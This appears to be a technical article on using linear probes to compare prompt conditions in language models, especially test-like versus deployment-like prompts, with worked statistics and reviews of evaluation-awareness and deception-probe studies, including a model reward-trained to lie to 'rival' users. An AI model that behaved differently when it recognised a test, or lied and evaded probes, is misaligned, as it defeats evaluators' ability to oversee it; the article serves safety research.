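# Linear probes for comparing prompt conditions in language models, and how to read null results

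## Activations, prompt conditions and linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. In language models, researchers mostly use probes to test whether a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover some fact about the input, such as its grammar or sentiment. They also use probes to compare prompt conditions, which are sets of prompts that differ in a chosen feature. They run two sets through the model and train a probe to tell which set a prompt came from.

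Comparing test-like and deployment-like prompts matters for safety testing because, if a model is in a different internal state during a test, its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their probes from pairs of prompts that opened with either "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" or "You are talking to a real user:". We can't usefully answer whether the model's activations differ between the two until we specify which numbers to compare and what would count as a difference.

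### From a prompt to an activation

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector for each number and passes these vectors, one per token position, through a stack of layers.

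Each layer in a transformer, the design behind current language models, has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other token positions, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP) then processes each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that after layer ℓ, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,

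h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

and h_ℓ is therefore the original token vector plus everything that every layer up to ℓ has added. This running sum is the residual stream. An activation, in what follows, is the vector of numbers at one layer and one token position.

In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers (a common width for models of seven or eight billion parameters), a 500-token prompt yields about 68 million numbers. This counts 33 vectors per position, one for the input to the first layer and one for each layer's output. Studies differ in where they record activations. For example, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used each layer's output before it was added to the residual stream.

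A probe needs one vector of fixed length per prompt, so the experimenter has to reduce this pile. Choosing a layer is one half of it. The other half is the token position, and here there are two usual answers. One is to take the last token of the prompt. In a model that generates text from left to right, a position receives information only from itself and from earlier positions, so the last one is the only position that can reflect the whole prompt. (In a chat model the last token is often a piece of formatting that opens the assistant's turn.) The other answer is pooling, which means combining the vectors from many positions into one, usually by averaging:

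h_mean = (1/T) · (h at position 1 + … + h at position T)

for a prompt of T tokens. Averaging retains signals that appear in the middle of a prompt and fade by its end. It also dilutes a signal that is present at only a few positions.

This choice can decide the result. For Nemotron3-49B, one of their six models, Heidari and colleagues found that probe scores at the last token separated evaluation from deployment prompts well in the earliest layers but were near chance in all later ones. When they averaged the scores over tokens, the middle layers separated the prompts too. Someone who had looked only at the last token of a middle layer would have reported no difference. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a similar dependence on token position in another set-up, in which probes predicted whether a model would emit a certain marker. The best of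 ten probes reached a median score of 0.66 (where 0.5 is chance) just before the model began its reasoning and 0.61 at the start of the reasoning. Further into the reasoning, probe scores fell near chance on two of the four benchmarks.

### The probe and two ways to fit it

Once each prompt has a single activation h, a vector of d numbers, the linear probe computes

s = w·h + b

where w is a list of d weights, w·h is the sum of each number in h times its weight, and b is a constant. The result s is the probe score. If s is above zero, the probe assigns the prompt to one class (say, test-like), and otherwise to the other. Geometrically, w is a direction in the d-dimensional space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

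The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016). Their paper, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They attached a probe to each block of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and had each probe predict what a picture showed. The error rate on new pictures was 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. Belinkov's (2021) review, *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

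There are many ways to choose w. Two of them account for most of the work on prompt conditions.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and looks for the w and b that make the true labels as probable as possible. With labels y = +1 and y = −1 for the two classes, it minimises

average of log(1 + e^(−y·s)) + (λ/2)·‖w‖²

over the training prompts. The second term is the L2 penalty: λ is a number that the experimenter sets, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Without the penalty the problem has no solution whenever some w separates the training classes perfectly, since doubling all the weights would then always improve the fit. With it, the procedure has to justify every large weight by a better fit.

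The difference-of-means method needs no optimisation. It subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other, giving w = μ₊ − μ₋. A natural choice of b puts the zero point halfway between the two averages. Heidari and colleagues computed their direction this way from only 16 pairs of prompts, scaled it to length one and dropped b. Dropping b shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the scores rank prompts.

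An invented example with d = 2 shows how the two methods differ. Suppose the first number in each activation is +1 for test-like prompts and −1 for deployment-like prompts, plus a disturbance u that varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose the second number is simply u. The class averages differ only in the first number, so the difference of means puts all its weight there, and a random test-like prompt outscores a random deployment-like one only about 68% of the time. Logistic regression with a light penalty finds w proportional to (1, −1), which subtracts the disturbance and separates the classes without error. However, the difference of means is more stable with few prompts and has nothing to tune. As λ grows, the direction that logistic regression finds turns towards the difference of means, provided the penalty leaves b alone, so changing λ moves the result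 between the two methods.

### Why a perfect fit means nothing

The number of prompts a fitted probe classifies correctly is uninformative if those prompts were used to fit it.

A linear probe can separate up to d + 1 points in d dimensions under any labelling, provided the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment such as three points on one line in a plane. Appending a 1 to each activation and b to w makes the score a weighted sum with d + 1 adjustable weights. Requiring the score to equal +1 or −1, depending on the label, for each of N prompts gives N linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If N is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, no equation's left side is a linear combination of the others, so a solution exists whatever the labels are. For example, if 1,000 prompts are labelled by coin toss and each activation has 4,096 numbers, there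 are 1,000 equations in 4,097 unknowns, and a probe can match every label even though the labels are random.

Going past d + 1 points does not help as quickly as one might hope. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many of the 2^N possible labellings of N points a linear classifier can realise. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation that adds one point at a time: a separable labelling of the old points extends to two labellings if some separating boundary can pass through the new point, and to one otherwise. With the constant b included, the count is

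2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For three points in a plane this gives 8, which is all of them. For four points it gives 14 out of 16; when the four form a square, the two failures are the labellings that put opposite corners together. At N = 2(d + 1) it gives exactly half. In 4,096 dimensions that is 8,194 prompts, so even with more than eight thousand coin-toss labels there is an even chance that a perfect separator exists.

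*Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls general position a rather weak condition, since points from common random distributions meet it with probability 1. But Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, argue that it usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, and that a linear classifier can then realise fewer labellings than Cover's formula gives. Activations from prompts that share a template plausibly concentrate in this way. Cover's formula therefore probably overstates what a probe can memorise in practice, by an amount that depends on the prompts. Training accuracy would become informative only if the overstatement were enormous.

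The simpler fitting method, difference of means, can also overfit. If the activations were random noise, with every number independent and of equal spread, a difference of means computed from 1,000 prompts with coin-toss labels in 4,096 dimensions would still match the labels of about 98% of those same prompts. Each prompt contributes to the average of its own class, and in so many dimensions that small contribution is usually enough for the probe to recover the prompt's label. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features may overfit, which would leave its measurements "entirely meaningless".

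### Scores on held-out prompts

The probe's accuracy should be measured on prompts that were not used to fit it. With coin-toss labels, the probe that classified all 1,000 training prompts correctly will be right about half the time on new ones, because the labels are unrelated to the activations.

When there are few prompts, setting some aside for testing leaves little training data, and cross-validation reduces this problem. In five-fold cross-validation, the experimenter divides the prompts into five parts, fits a probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been held out once. Every prompt then gets a score from a probe that was not trained on it. Choosing λ is part of the fitting, so it has to use only the four training parts. Near-copies of a prompt must stay in the same part, because a probe trained on one version of a passage can succeed on another by recognising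 the passage. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), which used a probe to recover which of nine sentences the experimenters had injected into a model's activations, grouped its five folds by passage for this reason or a similar one.

Held-out scores still need a summary number. Suppose twelve held-out prompts, four test-like and eight deployment-like, receive these scores:

- test-like: 2.1, 0.9, 0.4, −0.6
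- deployment-like: 0.7, −0.2, −0.5, −0.8, −1.1, −1.3, −1.9, −2.4

Accuracy is the share of prompts on the correct side of the threshold. With the threshold at zero, the probe classifies three of the four test-like prompts and seven of the eight deployment-like ones correctly, so its accuracy is 10/12, or 83%. But a rule that ignores the activations and labels every prompt "deployment-like" would get 67%, because eight of the twelve prompts are deployment-like. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the accuracies within each class, which gives (75% + 87.5%)/2 = 81% for the probe and 50% for the rule that always gives the same label.

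Unlike these two numbers, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the threshold is. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example (here, a test-like prompt) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. The example has 4 × 8 = 32 pairs of one positive and one negative prompt. The positive prompts at 2.1 and 0.9 each score higher than all eight negative ones, the one at 0.4 scores higher than seven, and the one at −0.6 scores higher than five. The total is 28, so the AUROC is 28/32 = 0.875.

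| Rule | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, threshold at 0 | 83% | 81% | 0.875 |
| Same probe, threshold at 1 | 75% | 62.5% | 0.875 |
| Always "deployment-like" | 67% | 50% | 0.5 |

The middle row is why papers on prompt conditions tend to use AUROC. When a probe is applied to a different kind of prompt from those it was fitted on, all scores often shift up or down together. Accuracy at the old threshold then drops sharply even though the ranking is intact. One can also choose a new threshold. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) picked the one that maximised Youden's J, which is equivalent to maximising balanced accuracy. Choosing the threshold on the same prompts used to measure the final accuracy inflates that accuracy but doesn't change the AUROC.

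AUROC can also fall below 0.5, as Heidari and colleagues saw at several layers, especially in the Olmo models. A value well below 0.5 on a large set means that the probe consistently ranks the prompts in the wrong order. The activations therefore do separate the two sets along w, but w doesn't have the same meaning in the new prompts as in the ones that produced it.

### Different in what respect?

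*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard models of this type, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. "Almost surely" means that with randomly initialised weights and ordinary training, the probability of a collision, where two prompts produce the same activations, is zero. Whether two prompt conditions produce any difference in activations is therefore a trivial question. Collisions are possible if someone gives two tokens exactly the same vector by hand, or if the model departs from the smooth mathematics of the proof, for example by rounding its numbers coarsely. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models. They also built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the activations at all positions of one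 layer.

The activations for "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and "You are talking to a real user:" differ, but so would the activations for two prompts that differ only by a comma. Averages over two sets of prompts will practically always differ too. Information about the condition is present in the activations whenever it is present in the text, so finding it there is unsurprising. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between containing information and having it in a usable form by comparing a photograph of a lion with a raw printout of the image file. The printout holds more information, but a person who needs to escape the lion can use only the photograph.

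A useful test must therefore specify how the activations might differ. A linear probe tests roughly whether a direction w, chosen using one set of prompts, gives systematically higher scores to new test-like prompts than to new deployment-like ones. The scores can fail to differ in this way even when all the activations are distinct, and they can differ for reasons unrelated to evaluation, such as the test-like prompts being longer.

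Held-out scores vary by chance, so judging whether a difference is systematic requires a statistical test. The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect. Here, it means that a new prompt's condition has no bearing on its probe score, so the AUROC would be 0.5 apart from chance. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the probe came from other data and the labels are unrelated to the scores, any four of the twelve prompts above are equally likely to be the test-like ones. There are 495 ways to pick four, and 12 of them give an AUROC of 0.875 or higher, so p = 12/495, or about 0.024. Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05. The 0.024 is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which would also depend on how plausible an effect was beforehand.

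If the same twelve prompts had given an AUROC of 0.75, the p-value would have been 53/495, about 0.11, and the test would not have rejected the null hypothesis. With a large set of prompts, the same AUROC would be clear evidence of a difference. A test on twelve prompts has little power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size when it exists. A high p-value from such a test is therefore weak evidence that the two conditions are alike.

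## Four ways to compare prompt conditions with a probe

In the twelve-prompt example, the question was whether probe scores separate test-like prompts from deployment-like ones. An experimenter might instead want to know whether a probe can tell the model's correct answers from its wrong ones equally well under both kinds of prompt. That takes a different design, and a difference found with one design need not appear with another. There are four ways to compare a condition A with a condition B:

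- With a condition probe, the label is the condition itself. The experimenter fits a probe to tell A prompts from B prompts and tests it on held-out prompts of both kinds.
- With refitted probes, the label is some other property, such as whether an answer is correct. The experimenter fits and tests one probe for that property inside A, fits and tests another inside B, and compares the two AUROCs.
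- With a frozen probe, the experimenter fits one probe for the property in A and applies it unchanged to B.
- With mean scores, the experimenter applies one probe to both conditions and compares the average score in each.

Differential discriminability is a difference between conditions in how well a probe separates two classes, so measuring it requires both classes within each condition. Only refitted and frozen probes measure it. A condition probe doesn't use classes within each condition, and mean scores average over them.

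The probe that Heidari and colleagues built from evaluation and deployment prompts is a condition probe. The two sets differ in wording, so a high AUROC is unsurprising, and we can't infer from it what the separating feature means. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, paired instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive and inserted a ready-made response after each. The responses stated no fact, so none was a lie. A probe still separated the two instructions with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000 when its test prompts shared game rounds with its training prompts, and 0.66 to 0.95 when both the rounds and the wordings were new. Someone who saw only these scores could mistake the probe for a lie detector.

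Mean scores carry less information still. Because the probe is linear, the mean score in a condition equals the score of that condition's mean activation. If a share p of the answers in a condition are correct, and correct and wrong answers have mean scores m₊ and m₋, the condition's mean score is

p·m₊ + (1 − p)·m₋

If the mean score is m₊ = 1.5 for correct answers and m₋ = −1.5 for wrong ones, raising the share of correct answers from 50% to 70% moves the overall mean from 0 to 0.6, even though the probe separates the two classes exactly as well as before. The gap between m₊ and m₋ can also shrink while the overall mean stays at 0. Analysis of variance treats a change in this gap as an interaction between class and condition.

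### Overlap, rotation and shift

How much a gap matters depends on the spread of the scores. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and let δ be the gap between the class means. The score of a random positive example minus that of a random negative one then also follows a bell curve, with mean δ and standard deviation σ√2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

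AUROC = Φ(δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A gap of δ = 3σ gives an AUROC of 0.983.

Suppose a frozen probe has an AUROC of 0.983 in condition A and 0.856 in condition B. One explanation is that the classes overlap more in B. Halving δ or doubling σ gives this result. (In the extreme case, δ is zero in every direction, and a linear probe at that layer and position can no longer find the information.) Another explanation is that the classes are as far apart as before, but along a different direction. If the line joining the two class averages has rotated by an angle θ, the gap along the frozen w is only δ·cos θ. When the spread is equal in all directions, a rotation of 60° halves the gap and again gives 0.856. Refitting the probe in B distinguishes the two explanations, since a refitted probe would get 0.983 after the rotation and 0.856 if the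 classes overlap more.

A uniform shift, by contrast, adds the same vector v to every activation in B and so adds w·v to every score. This can lower accuracy at the old threshold but doesn't change the AUROC. With σ = 1 and class means at +1.5 and −1.5, a threshold of zero classifies 93.3% of the answers correctly. After a shift of 1.5 along w, the wrong answers are centred on the threshold, half of them are misclassified, and accuracy drops to 74.9%. Someone who reported only accuracy might wrongly conclude that B had destroyed some of the information.

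Shifts don't affect a refitted probe because refitting can adjust b to cancel them. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) tested this in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* by running online comments and an instruction separately through BERT, a small language model from 2018. They then averaged each comment's vector with the instruction's vector, which halved every comment's vector and shifted them all by the same amount. They scored a probe for toxic comments by F1, which is out of 100 here and falls with both missed toxic comments and false alarms. The probe's F1 stayed between 60.47 and 60.49 whatever the instruction was.

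The table below shows the results the four designs would give for different changes from A to B. These results are for equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, a spread of 1 in every direction, and class averages 3 apart in A. Except in the last row, there are enough prompts to make fitting errors negligible. The first three result columns are AUROCs, and the mean score in A is 0.

| Change in B | Condition probe | Refitted in B | Frozen from A | Mean score in B | Reading |
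|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | No difference that these designs can detect |
| Shift of 3 at right angles to w | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | The conditions differ, but the property is equally readable |
| Shift of 1.5 along w | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.5 | Scores have moved and the ranking is intact; the old threshold is wrong |
| Class gap halved | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 | The classes overlap more |
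| Rotation by 60° | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0 | The property is equally readable, in a new direction |
| Rotation by 180° | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | The old direction now ranks the classes in reverse |
| Class gap zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No linearly readable information at this layer and position |
| None, but a poor refit | 0.50 | below 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | The fitting prompts are too few or unrepresentative |

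The condition probe is at chance in the overlap and rotation rows because A and B have the same overall average there. A null result from a condition probe therefore doesn't rule out a difference in discriminability. The wording of real prompts nearly always adds some shift, so a condition probe will usually do better than chance.

These readings are the simplest explanations, but there can be others. For example, rotation can produce a high refitted AUROC beside a low frozen one, but so can a disturbance that condition B adds along w. A refitted probe can subtract that disturbance using other numbers in the activation, as logistic regression did in the earlier example with two numbers.

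### Readable information and correct answers

Studies with refitted probes mostly find that a prompt that helps the model answer does not also make the relevant property easier to read from its activations. *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) probed models for the beliefs of characters in short stories and found that probe accuracy was sensitive to prompt changes, including ones that should have helped.

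Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy expected that an instruction relevant to the task would improve a probe and that an irrelevant one would not. They wrote five instruction templates for each of four tasks, plus five templates made of random words. They put each in front of texts from eight datasets, ran the result through BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2, and fitted a new logistic regression probe every time. For toxic comments, with activations from the last layer averaged over tokens, the F1 scores were:

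| Text before the comment | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.65 | 60.25 |
| Random words | 61.11 | 59.28 |
| Instruction about toxicity | 61.55 | 59.63 |
| Instruction about sentiment | 61.57 | 59.64 |
| Instruction about topic | 61.09 | 59.84 |

The toxicity instruction added 0.9 points for BERT, but an instruction about sentiment added just as much, and random words added half as much. In GPT-2, every prefix made the probe worse. Many of these differences were statistically significant, as expected with 64,000 test comments, but they were tiny and did not increase with the instruction's relevance. Without the random-word baseline, the BERT results would look like modest support for the original hypothesis. All three models are small and none was trained to follow instructions, so the finding may not carry over to current chat models.

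Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, used larger models and a bigger contrast between prompts. They compared ten minimal prompts, which gave the text without explaining the task, with ten prompts that stated the task and the allowed labels. They tested three Llama models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, each with and without instruction training, on three datasets. On SST2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training averaged 69.2% accuracy with minimal prompts and 85.4% with instructions. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 82.6% to 77.6%. The model's answer was taken to be the label word it scored higher as its next token.

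Pecher and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to each layer's activations for every prompt. In the middle layers, accuracy was high with both kinds of prompt and only slightly higher with instructions. So the minimal prompts seem to have hurt the model's output much more than they hurt the sentiment information a probe could read. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, however, probes on Llama-3.1-8B did significantly better with instructions in the middle layers, while probes on Llama-2 stayed around chance.

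They also found that probe accuracy peaked near layer 20 and fell towards chance in the last layers. I would be wary of interpreting the drop as lost information.

For a task with two labels, comparing the scores of the two label words is a linear probe on the last activation, apart from a rescaling that doesn't change which word scores higher. On SST2 this probe was right 85% of the time, so the last layer has a direction that separates the sentences well. If a fitted probe on the same token is near chance, the fitting failed to find that direction.

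*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse pattern, in which discriminability falls but answer accuracy does not. The probes use activations and other internal signals, recorded while the model writes its answer, to predict whether that answer is correct. The researchers compared three endings to the same question: one asked for only the final answer, one asked for a single sentence of reasoning first, and one asked the model to think step by step. They fitted new probes for each ending, on about 1,000 science questions (ARC) and 1,221 common-sense questions, with Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

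Asking for reasoning did not reduce answer accuracy, but the probes were generally weakest with one sentence of reasoning. They did better with step-by-step reasoning, occasionally matching or beating their performance on direct answers. Srey and colleagues suggest that a single sentence adds stock phrases but little information about correctness, while long reasoning adds information that is diluted when the probe averages over all tokens. Their follow-up tests, which removed irrelevant sentences or averaged over only selected tokens, gave mixed results and only partly support the dilution explanation. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, reasoning could improve both accuracy and how well the probes separated correct from incorrect answers, most clearly for Gemma.

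The size of these effects is uncertain. Each comparison used one random split with a fifth of the questions held out, or about 200 for ARC. If four in five of those answers are correct, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of roughly 0.04. The pattern recurs across two models and several signals, which strengthens the evidence, but the signals share the same questions, so they aren't independent confirmations.

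Correctness labels, unlike the labels in the toxicity and sentiment studies, depend on the prompt, so the correct and incorrect classes can contain different questions in each condition. If reasoning fixes the mistakes that were easiest to detect, the remaining ones will be harder to detect, and the AUROC will fall even if the model encodes its uncertainty just as well as before. This can happen even when overall accuracy is the same, since the model can get different questions wrong.

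### Perfect aliasing

In Jayabahu's main experiment, a frozen probe fails almost completely. The experiment uses a game in which the system prompt, the text placed before the conversation, states a secret bit (0 or 1). A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival asks for the bit, and the model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied in every rival round tested, fitted a probe for the secret bit on ally rounds, and applied that probe to rival rounds. At the final layer, its AUROC averaged 0.006 over three training runs.

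In ally rounds, the secret bit and the answer the model should give are always the same. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two labels perfect aliasing. A "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" fitted on ally rounds use identical labels, so they are the same probe. In rival rounds the two labels are opposites, so that probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. An AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is therefore also an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, and it doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

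A toy version shows why the ally rounds can't settle the matter. Suppose the activation holds the secret bit as a number t and the prescribed answer as a number a, each either +1 or −1, and the probe computes

s = w_t·t + w_a·a

In ally rounds a = t, so s = (w_t + w_a)·t, and any weights with a positive sum rank the rounds perfectly. In rival rounds a = −t, so s = (w_t − w_a)·t, and the ranking is perfect if w_t > w_a and perfectly reversed if w_t < w_a. Fitting the probe on both kinds of round, with the secret bit as the label, forces both w_t + w_a and w_t − w_a to be positive, which rules out a probe that relies mainly on the prescribed answer.

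Probes that Jayabahu fitted on a mix of ally and rival rounds scored 1.000 on the same held-out rival rounds in all three runs. Four other reward-trained configurations showed the same contrast: probes fitted on ally rounds had AUROCs of 0.000 to 0.056, and probes fitted on the mix had AUROCs of 1.000. The game assigned new code letters to 0 and 1 in every round to keep the probes from just detecting the letter the model was about to output.

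The mixed probes had about 700 rounds to train on and the ally probes only about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare them with equal numbers of rounds. The smaller training set probably isn't the main reason for the difference in scores, because a probe with too little data should score near 0.5, and a score of 0.006 means that almost every pair was ranked in the wrong order. Aliasing doesn't always cause a reversal either. Two models that had learned to give every rival the same answer, whatever the bit, had ally-fitted AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

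The more serious limit is that the prompt states the secret bit, so a mixed probe may just be detecting a copy of the input. Jayabahu built a version in which the model has to work out the bit, for example by checking which of two queues holds fewer items. In Gemma-2-9B with an instruction to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying in this version of the game, but it doesn't show that the reward-trained model works out and keeps such a bit.

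### When refitted and frozen probes disagree

Aliasing can also make the scores of refitted probes differ between conditions when a frozen probe's scores barely do. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen wordings of the instruction about rivals, with 1,000 rounds for each. A single probe, fitted on the ally rounds of one reference wording, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 when applied to the other fourteen. Probes refitted on each wording's ally rounds had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on its rival rounds, which on its own would suggest that some wordings reverse the model's representation of the truth. For one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally round correctly, but on the same rival rounds the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986.

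The activations did change with the wording. Jayabahu ran the same 400 rounds under every wording and measured how far each activation moved from its counterpart under the reference wording. If a wording shifted all activations by the same vector, the average distance between counterparts would equal the distance between the two averages. In rival rounds, the first distance was 1.05 times the second at layer 4 and 1.24 times the second at layer 32, so the change was almost a pure shift in the early layer and depended more on the individual round in the last layer. The secret bit was still readable along the frozen probe's direction despite this change, so most of the spread among the refitted probes reflects differences in the directions found by fitting.

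A frozen probe can mislead just as badly. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the game with a stated bit to the game with an inferred bit, the AUROC in the reward-trained Gemma model fell as low as 0.282. Probes refitted on the inferred bit reached 1.000 by layer 24, though the two sets of test rounds were not identical. The model's activations still contained the information, but the old probes used the wrong direction to read it. Jayabahu also cites a 2026 paper by Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, which describes context as rotating and rescaling the direction for true and false statements while leaving the information in place.

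Srey and colleagues found that frozen probes performed worse on new datasets, though a new dataset is a larger change than a new prompt wording. For Qwen-3-8B, probes on activations averaged over tokens and layers had a mean AUROC of 0.797 on a different dataset of the same type, such as another set of trivia questions, and 0.640 on a different type of task, such as yes/no questions after trivia. Probes fitted and tested within one dataset averaged 0.828 across five models, so information about correctness was available within the datasets, but much of it did not transfer. Probes that used only three summary numbers instead of whole activations started lower, at 0.756, but still had 0.746 on a different type of task. A drop in a frozen probe's performance is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, unless a well-fitted probe in the new condition also performs worse.

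## Controls for other differences between the prompts

A condition probe with a high AUROC shows that the activations for two sets of prompts differ along some direction. But test-like and deployment-like prompts usually differ in many ways. Benchmark questions tend to be formal, follow a fixed layout and offer lettered options, while users' messages are mostly conversational. Each of these features is a confound because it varies with the prompt condition and could explain the probe's success even if the model represents nothing about being tested.

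### A test-versus-deployment probe and its baselines

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* fits difference-of-means probes on six datasets at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The main probe's dataset has 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", with "Yes" and "No" as lettered options. The researchers ran each question once with each answer filled in and recorded the activations at the answer. The two versions of a question differ only in that answer, so differences in layout between benchmarks and chats can't have shaped the probe's direction.

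The researchers then applied the probe to a mix of test and deployment prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), averaging the scores over each prompt's tokens. The AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction at the same layer, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation and wasn't just relying on "spurious correlations".

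These baselines are too weak for that conclusion. Length and special characters are only two features, and no baseline used the words of the prompts. The test prompts could differ from the deployment prompts in vocabulary, topic or layout without affecting any of the three comparisons. The researchers noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structured or formatted elements, and that some misclassified deployment prompts were maths questions like those in benchmarks.

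Another of their six datasets provides a tougher comparison, because its true/false questions about ordinary facts, such as whether cells are "the complex units of life", have nothing to do with testing or deployment. The best probe fitted on it had an AUROC of 0.795 on the same SAD prompts, nearly as high as the main probe. The two directions may overlap, or both may line up with some other difference between the SAD prompts. Either way, a probe can reach an AUROC of about 0.8 on these prompts without being fitted to detect evaluation. The researchers also chose each probe's layer by its AUROC on SAD, which favours the fitted probes over the baselines.

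### Crossing context with format

A more direct approach is to build prompts in which format and context vary separately. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this with four sets of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

- Benchmark questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K (grade-school maths) are evaluation prompts in benchmark format.
- Opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, are deployment prompts in free form.
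- Opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogue, are evaluation prompts in free form.
- ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, turned into multiple-choice questions or structured word problems are deployment prompts in benchmark format.

The standard probe used only the first two sets, as earlier studies had done. The paired probe used all four, with context as the label. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

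| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | Rewritten ShareGPT messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

With each set weighted equally, the standard probe's output matches the context 51% of the time and the format 98% of the time. Format and context always agree in the standard training data, so they are perfectly aliased, as in Jayabahu's ally rounds. Results were similar at other layers from 8 to 31, where the standard probe misclassified 94.3% to 94.6% of the rewritten messages.

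Two further checks narrow down what the standard probe was using. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout, and the probe classified almost none of these as evaluation, so formality alone was not enough to produce that classification. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites had accidentally included answers, which hid part of the effect of format. Removing these answers raised the share classified as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%.

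The paired probe's success is harder to interpret. All of its deployment prompts come from ShareGPT and none of its evaluation prompts do, so it could be detecting the source. Devbunova tested it on a random fifth of the same four sets, which doesn't by itself prevent a ShareGPT message from being in the training data while its rewrite is in the test data. The MuTual lines are also only a proxy for conversational evaluation. Each is a single line from a dialogue, without the question that made the dialogue a test, and they are shorter than the other prompts. A probe that classifies all of them correctly may only have learned to recognize MuTual lines. Training on another conversational benchmark and testing on MuTual would help show whether it has learned more than that.

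The experiment used only linear probes on one model with 8 billion parameters. It shows that the usual training data can produce a format detector. Devbunova doesn't claim that the model lacks a representation of evaluation, and the experiment doesn't show this.

Whether to treat format as a confound depends on what is being tested. Users rarely send four-option exam questions, so a model can reasonably infer "this is a test" from the layout, but this will count as an error under labels based on where the prompt came from. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a marker to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. With a system prompt that reminded the model of this role, it added the marker on 99.7% of MMLU questions, 14.8% of real user messages from the WildChat collection and 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety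 benchmark. If the marker is a fair guide, the evaluations this model recognises are mostly exams, although the training may have strengthened that tendency. Controlling for format is therefore right when testing whether the model represents evaluation as something separate from exam-like layout, but it would remove part of the answer when testing whether the model's state differs between typical tests and typical use.

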